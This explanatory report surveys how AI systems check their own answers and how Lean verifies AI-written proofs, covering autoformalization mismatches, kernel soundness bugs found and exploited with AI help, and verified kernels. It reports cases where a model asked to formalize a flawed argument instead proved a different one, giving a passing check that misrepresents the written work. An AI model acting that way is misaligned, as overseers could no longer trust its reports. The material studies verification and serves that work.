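Zou and colleagues tested this on 170 competition problems with seven model settings, giving 1,190 answers. The full system raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%, compared with 54.4% for the backward check alone and 61.4% for the forward check alone. It corrected 261 wrong answers and changed 22 right answers to wrong ones. The best earlier method they tried, in which a model revises its work using its own feedback, reached 52.2%.

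Three of the models ran both with and without "thinking", a mode in which they reason for longer before answering. Comparing the two modes is a rough test of Lu and colleagues' idea that built-in checks leave less for a separate check to do.

| Model | Thinking | Before BiVerify | After BiVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 44.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 88.8% | 88.8% |
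| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 22.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On, low effort | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 36.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On, low effort | 37.6% | 45.9% |

With thinking on, DeepSeek and GPT gained less from BiVerify, as the idea predicts, but Gemini gained more. Turning on thinking helped DeepSeek much more than BiVerify did. The older self-correction methods lowered DeepSeek's accuracy with thinking on by 2 to 7 points, so Huang and colleagues' warning still applies to some newer models.

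These figures include answers that had not passed both checks when the system ran out of attempts, so they measure how well BiVerify revises answers. A system that showed only approved answers could have a different accuracy.

### Agents that test their own work

A model that can run programs has another source of evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model's checks of its own answers can help when they draw on new information, such as a source the model had not consulted, or focus on one disputed claim.

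*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers used language models to identify when an agent first had a complete solution and what the agent then concluded from its own checks. The official tests for each task determined whether that solution was correct.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. When an agent found no problem, its solution was correct only 52% of the time.

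The tasks were hard. The averages imply that only about 30% of the agents' first complete solutions were correct, so the verifier gain was roughly 20 points. By the time the agents finished, repairs and other changes had raised their success rate by an average of 25 points. These agents gained far more from self-verification than Lu and colleagues' strongest models did, probably because a failed command can reveal a mistake that the model would miss by reasoning alone.

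Luo and colleagues then trained three Qwen3.5 models to check their work better. Each model wrote a solution, and a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to check and repair it. The smaller models learned from these checks and repairs. Their success rates rose by 10 to 17 points, 4 to 9 points more than when they learned from complete solutions by GLM-5.2. The models seem to have benefited more from training on their own typical mistakes than from examples of GLM-5.2 checking its own, better work.

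### Tests with newer models

Lu and colleagues tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, which are old by late 2026. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a small test with newer commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Opus then reviewed them in a new session, without the original conversation. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models also reviewed them.

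GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than Opus. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Opus, so being a different model was not enough to make it a better reviewer. But Opus and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement could come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from combining the two models.

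Song has only transcribed results for the Opus reviews, not the original output, and left out one set of self-reviews because their origin was uncertain. The planted errors also differ from mistakes that Opus would have made unprompted. The experiment can therefore show whether Opus finds planted errors in its own documents, but not whether it overlooks errors that come from its own misunderstandings. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that another model would help most with errors of this second kind.

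## Machine-checked proofs and what they state

The proof checker Lean only applies fixed rules of logic, so a language model's misunderstandings cannot affect how it checks a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the *kernel* ultimately accepts or rejects each proof in Lean.

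When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code. The kernel cannot check whether that statement matches the theorem a paper states in words, because it has no access to the paper.

The question matters more now that AI models do much of the translating. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 work-years and has roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI produced in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, far more than anyone is likely to read.

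### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a formal version that looks right at first:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

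Lean accepts this line anyway, because the line only defines a statement without asserting that it is true. A proof would be separate code, and Lean would reject any attempt at one. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero corrects the statement.

This mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the corrected code had "n = 4" instead of "n ≥ 3". Fermat proved that case, so a model could write a fairly short proof. Lean would accept it even if the code named the result "FermatsLastTheorem", because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, warns that a check mark can "certify the wrong theorem". Google DeepMind's Aletheia made a similar mistake in ordinary language when 50 of its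 correct proofs relied on unintended readings of Erdős's problems.

Xena's post recommends asking four questions about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, also lists this among the things a reader must check, and notes that it is hard for people who are not Lean experts. Palomar is a registry of Lean-verified mathematics that opened in August 2026 to make such claims clearer.

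Another safeguard is to fix the statement before the model writes a proof. The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, describe a program for this called Comparator. Someone writes a "challenge", a Lean file with gaps, and the model fills them in. In one example, the challenge requires a number called "large" and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution uses 38. Comparator checks the solution against the challenge, so the model can't make its task easier by changing the theorem. But someone still has to check that the challenge states what its author intended, because 38 would pass even if the author had wanted a number in the millions.

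### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics papers, some with Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups of results. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors.

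Xena's post gives two figures for how much of the release came with Lean code. The first is "around 45%" of the papers, or about 325. The second is 290 theorems, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem belonged to a different one. Both could be right if some papers share a theorem, which is plausible because OpenAI grouped related papers together. The post doesn't explain the difference, and 45% may be a loose estimate.

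For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Xena's author has the impression that the company published the collection while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. OpenAI's repository includes a Comparator challenge for this paper, but the challenge's main theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena's author calls this an impressive achievement in itself. Still, Lean has not checked the proof of the whole conjecture, as a reader might assume on seeing that the paper came with Lean code.

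The other 250 or so formal statements may well match their papers, and the post gives no reason to expect otherwise, but many have not yet been checked systematically.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A formal proof would have exposed such an error. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers without Lean code do not give an error rate, because they reflect only the errors readers had found in the first five weeks.

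### Thousands of lines behind one statement

A person who knows Lean can spot the mistake in the Fermat example in a few seconds because the statement uses only familiar ideas. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. Many of these definitions are already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which Hales says has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors. Human experts check what goes into Mathlib, so a reader can usually rely on its definitions, but any definitions it lacks need to be checked separately.

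The classification of finite simple groups shows how much work this can involve. A group is a mathematical structure that can describe symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The final statement is about five lines long, but its file draws on more than 250,000 lines of code in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Xena's author estimates that about 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. The author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

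According to the post, Axiom's proof is the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right. This argument has some merit, although it sounds circular. If the definitions left out one of the sporadic groups, the formal theorem would be false, and Lean would reject any proof.

The opposite mistake, a definition that accidentally let in extra groups, would be harder to notice. Every finite simple group would still be on the list, and the proof might even be easier. A definition broad enough to cover every group would make the theorem trivial. A proof is therefore good evidence that the list includes every finite simple group, but not that it excludes other groups.

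A formal statement of an unproved conjecture has no proof to show that it is at least true. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. People can still check the definitions in that code by reading them or by testing them on simple cases.

### A correct formal proof of an incorrect argument

Even when the formal statement matches the announced theorem, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization:

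- *Translating a proof.* The theorem already has a correct Lean statement, and a model uses a written proof as a guide to writing a formal one. The model succeeds if Lean accepts the result without gaps or extra axioms.
- *Translating a text.* A model translates every definition, statement and argument in a paper or book, and has to preserve what each of them means.

Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is correct. To demonstrate this, Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factors this expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because the original expression equals 1 at *x* = 0 and the product equals −1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative when *x* is at least −1.

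When asked to write the bad argument in Lean, the model instead wrote a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the formal proof had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound. VeriCoT could make the same kind of mistake by supplying a good argument for Dana's free entry that the model never gave.

Bastounis and colleagues explain this by pointing to the usual procedure, in which the model revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation will never pass, so the model can finish only by producing a proof that departs from the argument. The procedure doesn't check whether the two match.

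### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It published a written proof along with Lean code. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of the code, lists two formal theorems that hold for every positive viscosity. The first is that a fluid filling all of space can have a smooth starting state and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. The second is a similar result for flows that are periodic in space. These are two of the official alternatives for solving the prize problem.

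Lean accepted the proof, so the formal theorem is proved. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof is right. They say that Lean checked a different argument from the written one, and they give two examples.

The first concerns an operation that reverses a derivative taken in a fixed direction. If *F* is the input and *N*⁻¹*F* the output, the two versions give these bounds:

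Written proof: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ up to order *m* ≤ *Cₘ* × ‖*F*‖ up to order *m* + 4

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ up to order *m* ≤ *Kₘ* × ‖*F*‖ up to order *m* + 5

Here "‖*F*‖ up to order *r*" means the largest absolute value that *F* or any of its first *r* derivatives reaches. *Cₘ* and *Kₘ* are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of *F*.

The written bound is still correct, because four extra derivatives are enough. *F* can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, *k*. If its first *m* + 4 derivatives are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4) as the frequency grows. Taking *m* derivatives of the output can multiply them by |*k*|*ᵐ*, and reversing the derivative can multiply them by roughly another |*k*|, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite for any power above 2, so the third power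 is sufficient. The Lean proof uses a fourth power and so needs a fifth derivative. Since *F* is smooth, it has as many derivatives as either version needs.

The second mismatch is larger. Part of the proof shows that two solutions must be identical, which requires limiting the effect of the difference between their pressures. The bound in the written proof depends on the size of the difference between the two flows in a region, while the bound in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, and one does not simply follow from the other.

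The arguments behind these bounds also differ. The written proof cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a different argument that needs only an easier version of that theorem. This may be because formal code can't cite a publication. It has to include a proof of everything it uses or import one from a library, so a model has good reason to choose the easier result to prove.

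Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code does not guarantee the written proof, and the examples support this. But the code still gives some support to the written proof's strategy, because in both examples it proves a similar bound that serves the same purpose in the overall argument. Mathematicians still have to check the exact inequalities in the written proof.

GPT-6 Astra also helped document both mismatches, taking about three minutes for each. The researchers had told it which part of the proof to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, and they checked the details by hand. The exercise shows that a model can confirm a suspected mismatch, but it does not measure how many a model would miss in an ordinary review. The researchers also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the related Euler equations, but they have done only a preliminary examination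 of it.

### The limits of faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument relies on definitions that may not refer to anything.

A textbook author might give a polynomial equation containing a number *n* and several unknowns, and define *s* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author might then set *r* = 1/(*s* + 1) and remark that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

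This identity holds for every number, so it is easy to prove in Lean. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then neither *s* nor *r* exists. For example, *x* + *y* = *n* always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0.

A model can still produce code that Lean accepts. Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code would set *s* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean would confirm that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. The formal proof is correct, but it is about a number the textbook never defined.

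To avoid this, a translator has to determine whether *s* exists. No program can do so for every equation with at least nine unknowns besides *n*. The proof builds on the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Even a program that could tell whether any other program will eventually stop, which is impossible, could not settle every case. More complicated definitions make the problem harder, without limit.

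The result applies to a translator that must always either translate faithfully or correctly report that it can't be done. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I don't know". A translator could also add the condition "if *s* exists" and tell the reader, but the translation would then no longer make the author's original claim. The Navier–Stokes mismatches probably have a simpler cause, which is that a model can pass Lean's check without following the written argument.

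Developers can ask other models to check whether a translation is faithful, but this has not always worked. In spring 2026, Meta presented a Lean library based on 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 verified declarations, which Hales includes in a list of milestones. Other models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then read some of the code. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry section, the project had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These comments cover only a small part of the library, but they show that the checking models had missed serious mistakes.

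Such mistakes can spread if other people build on the code. If a shared library has a wrong definition, Lean can still correctly check every later theorem that uses it, but those theorems will be about the wrong thing. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warns that doing it poorly would probably cause "lasting damage".

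### The theorem and the written argument

The dispute is easy to misread because "proof" can mean either OpenAI's paper or its Lean code. The mismatches are a reason to examine the paper more closely, but they do not weaken the formal theorem. Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, an article on the Greek site Techmaniacs, presented them as a reason to doubt that OpenAI's proof is valid. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

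Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, replies that people should validate the Lean code, not the paper. Villatoro read the 166-page paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in places. Villatoro is certain that an AI wrote the paper from the finished Lean proof, though the post offers no direct evidence. If so, the mismatches arose when a model translated Lean into English.

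Villatoro also argues that nobody yet knows whether the Lean proof is correct. It has more than 423,500 lines, and Villatoro thinks a conceptual error in any one of them would invalidate it.

A model writing a Lean proof may misunderstand an intermediate result and prove something slightly different from what it intended. The formal version of the result is still true, and later steps can use only that version. The misunderstanding might confuse someone reading the code, but it can't make the final theorem false. A conceptual error affects what has been proved only if it is in the final statement or the definitions it depends on.

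To know what OpenAI proved, people need only read the final statement and follow its definitions, not read all 423,500 lines. This should be easier than for the classification of finite simple groups, since the Navier–Stokes equations rest largely on derivatives and integrals, which Mathlib already defines.

A mathematician may know that a theorem is true and still want to know why. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but describes this as basically an appeal to authority, and calls a formal certificate "an unsatisfying substitute for human skepticism". Bastounis and colleagues worry that if mathematicians accept a written proof because of Lean code that follows a different argument, they may learn a method that doesn't work, and future AI models may train on it.

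### The logic behind Lean

Trust in a formal theorem also depends on Lean's logic. If its rules allowed a contradiction, they would allow a proof of anything, including the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Hales approaches this question through a crisis that began in 1901, when Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory avoid the paradox by ruling out such a set. Russell's type theory avoids it by sorting mathematical objects into types and treating an expression like "a set that contains itself" as a syntax error.

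Most mathematicians are used to set theory, but Lean is based on a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to express the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, in this type theory. The paper also shows how to express a version of the type theory in ZFC with added axioms that extremely large infinite sets exist.

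The second translation matters most for reliability. It means that a contradiction in that version of type theory would also produce one in the extended set theory, so the type theory is at least as safe as a system mathematicians already know well. Nobody can prove that set theory is free of contradictions without relying on other assumptions, so this guarantee is not absolute. It also applies only to the rules as Werner wrote them down. Lean's kernel is a program that applies such rules, and a bug in it could let through a proof that the rules forbid.

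## Errors in the proof checker itself: Lean in 2026

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof that a famous conjecture is false. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. People using AI models soon found more such bugs, and by October Lean came with a new kernel that Anthropic's Claude had written and proved consistent.

### A small program with the final say

People and models usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. A tactic can be complicated and contain bugs, but it must produce a *proof term*, a complete proof in the kernel's simple language. The kernel only checks these terms, so according to the Lean Language Reference, the system's manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness.

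Suppose the theorem is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One proof term is `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. It takes a proof *h* of "P and Q", which consists of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and swaps the two parts. The kernel determines that the result proves "Q and P" and compares this with the theorem. If a tactic failed to swap the parts, the result would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject the term.

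Lean checks a term the same way whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model wrote it. A term that breaks the rules fails, even if it came from a model's misreading of the theorem or attempt to cheat.

The design also makes every proof check depend on the kernel. In Lean, `False` is a statement with no proof. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, it will accept a proof of any statement. For years, such a bug was a remote worry. Mario Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history.

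### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. De Moura writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

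The two kernels had unrelated bugs. Lean lets users define types of data whose members contain collections of other members, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The official kernel converts these definitions into a simpler form, and the conversion could drop some parts before the kernel had checked them. Nanoda checked those parts, but it failed to check a detail in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof used an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it where the official kernel never checked.

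Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one. Its description, *Lean-for-Lean*, had already warned that lean4lean derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

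According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even when people used Comparator, the program that checks a proof against a fixed statement. At the time, Comparator relied on the official kernel to check the proof.

The disproof had to send its definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have caught the error. Some people suggested restricting direct access. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

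Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames Lean's design for the errors. In the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, programs outside the kernel build users' more complicated data types from a few basic axioms in the kernel. A mistake in those programs cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles complicated types itself, so it has more places for bugs.

On July 30, Paulson also questioned the value of independent checkers and said he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases.

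### The search for more bugs

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes, and de Moura writes that nanoda caught all the underlying mistakes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three of the six were definite soundness bugs, one was a possible one, and two were not known to affect soundness. Only one of the six could have let a false proof through Comparator. These cases partly answer Paulson's objection, although people found the bugs by searching for them, not because nanoda had rejected a published theorem.

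Later in August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes how other kernels fared.

| Fault | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| The answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier | Rejected both false proofs |
| The kernel could treat a malformed expression as an ordinary object when it should have rejected it | Accepted the false proof |
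| A counter used to manage memory could overflow, which corrupted the data | Unaffected |

The malformed expression is the most worrying case because a single weakness was enough to get a false proof past both Lean's own kernel and nanoda. Kumar's earlier disproof had combined two different bugs, one of which nanoda's developers had already fixed, and de Moura had concluded that checking with an independent kernel still worked. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not share the weakness, even though it is the less independent of the two outside kernels.

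All three faults required a deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The faults matter to someone checking a proof from an untrusted source, but are very unlikely to affect a mathematician's own work by accident. However, an OpenAI agent turned a report of the first fault into two working exploits, so finding such inputs no longer requires a rare human expert.

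### Compilation, axioms and several kernels

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category as a precaution, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

Once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one, they need to compile the code, which can be hard for a large proof. Xena reports that attempts to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory until the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling can also be dangerous, because Lean code can run other programs or delete files, so careful users do it in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer.

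Successful compilation is not enough. Lean's editor displays blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel accepts its proof, but these also appear if the theorem relies on an earlier one with a gap in it. Lean treats each gap as an axiom, so users can find gaps by asking for a list of the axioms behind the theorem. An ordinary proof should use at most three:

- `propext`: statements that imply each other are equal.
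- `Classical.choice`: one can choose a member of any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound`: when forming a new type by grouping related objects together, one can treat the members of a group as equal.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a very short proof that received blue check marks. The security company Trail of Bits had found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave different results in its logical definition and in the compiled version that runs. Combining the two results produced a contradiction.

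The kernel worked correctly in this case. Lean allows a proof to use the result of running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the kernel then accepts that result without checking it. Lean records this as an extra axiom. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth entry and known that the proof depended on the compiler. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

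The list of axioms cannot reveal a bug in the kernel. To find one, users export the finished proof as plain data and check it with other kernels. Since October, a single command has made this easier. The command's strictest mode uses the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

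### A kernel that Claude wrote

Running more kernels makes it more likely that one will catch a false proof, but each may have its own bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, wanted a kernel proven never to accept a false theorem. Such kernels already existed for simpler systems; Paulson mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the work began on July 30 with a different plan. Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify, in terms of set theory, each step of every proof it checked. This would have guaranteed each proof separately without showing that the program was correct in general. After a few weeks, the modified nanoda could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

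This attempt produced a tool that builds all of Lean's complicated data types from five basic ones and proves that they behave as they should. This is close to the approach Paulson recommends. The tool also caught both exploits of the equality fault.

Breitner then turned to con-leche, a kernel written in Lean itself. Claude wrote the program and the proof of its consistency, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof covers every run of the program, so con-leche does not have to justify each step while it runs. On Mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

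The consistency proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory, following a method by Carneiro. Each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. Statements are types in Lean, so a proof of a statement corresponds to a member of that statement's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation of this kind. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would therefore have a member, which is impossible.

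That makes a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof impossible in con-leche, provided that several other things hold:

- *The official kernel checked the consistency proof correctly.* A bug there could have let a mistake through. But the known kernel bugs need carefully constructed input, so Claude is unlikely to have triggered one by accident, and users can run nanoda on the same proof.
- *Set theory is consistent.* As with Werner's translation of type theory, the guarantee is only as good as the set theory behind it.
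- *Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly.* The consistency proof is about con-leche's source code. A computer runs a translated version of that code, with the help of other programs that manage memory and handle large numbers.

The consistency theorem is itself a formal statement, so people have to read it to be sure it has the intended meaning. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, also includes the operating system and the hardware.

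Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses the risk from Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking method. Con-leche and con-ron use different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both would have the same bug. But con-ron depends on con-leche's consistency proof, so a mistake in that proof could affect both.

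### Checking the checker

Con-leche guards against errors in the official kernel, but the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. A third program could check the official kernel's work, but that program might be wrong too. A chain of checkers must go on forever, return to an earlier checker, or end with something that people accept without a further check.

Having con-leche check its own consistency proof would not show that con-leche is reliable, because a faulty checker might accept the proof just as a reliable one would.

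Gödel's second incompleteness theorem describes a similar limit in logic. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program can list. Let Con(T) be the standard arithmetical statement that no proof from T's axioms ends in a contradiction. Then T does not prove Con(T).

Lean's logic includes arithmetic, and a program can list its axioms. If the logic is consistent, then, it cannot prove its own consistency. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic can prove, Lean cannot prove con-leche consistent either, unless the proof starts from an additional assumption. Claude's proof has such an assumption. In outline, it establishes

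Con(S) → Con(C)

where S is the set theory used for the interpretation and C is everything con-leche can accept. Gödel's theorem allows Lean to prove this conditional. It does not allow Lean to prove Con(S) as well, because Con(C) would then follow.

The theorem gives no reason to think that Lean's logic or set theory is inconsistent. It also allows a proof in a stronger theory that Lean's logic is consistent, although anyone relying on that proof would have to trust the stronger theory. Finally, it allows Lean to prove that a program follows a given set of rules. This matters most in practice because the kernel bugs of 2026 were programming mistakes, not contradictions in Lean's rules.

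Even without Gödel's theorem, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

### Faults that several kernels would have to share

The chain therefore ends with assumptions that nobody has proved, but one wrong assumption often won't be enough to hide a false proof. The table lists the kernels that should still reject the false proof, as long as they have no other fault that would let it through.

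| Location of the fault | Kernels that should still reject a false proof |
|---|---|
| The official kernel's own code | nanoda, con-leche, con-ron |
| Lean's compiler or runtime | nanoda, con-ron |
| Rust's compiler or runtime | Official kernel, con-leche |
| The rules of Lean's logic | con-leche, con-ron |
| Con-leche's consistency proof | Official kernel, nanoda |
| Set theory | Possibly none |

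The choice of kernels matters as much as their number. Nanoda and con-ron both depend on Rust, so a user who ran only those two would be exposed to a bug in the Rust compiler. If Lean's rules contained a contradiction, the official kernel and nanoda would accept a proof that exploited it, because they only apply the rules. Con-leche and con-ron would reject the proof, because everything they accept has an interpretation in set theory.

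*Trust* compares several kernels to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, where only the area common to all of them has to be free of soundness problems. The overlap that matters is the set of false proofs that every kernel accepts, not the set of bugs they share. One proof can exploit a different bug in each kernel, which is how Kumar's disproof got past two kernels with no bug in common. An attacker can search for such a proof, so multiplying the kernels' individual failure rates would underestimate the risk.

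Lean's developers expect to add lean4lean to the verified kernels. In October, de Moura predicted that its verification would be complete within a few months. By early December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, but nobody had published it. The result would be especially useful because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

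The new kernels soon had an important proof to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17 million lines of code. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By that evening, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed these results:

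| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compilation | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted |
| nanoda, whole exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version, whole exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
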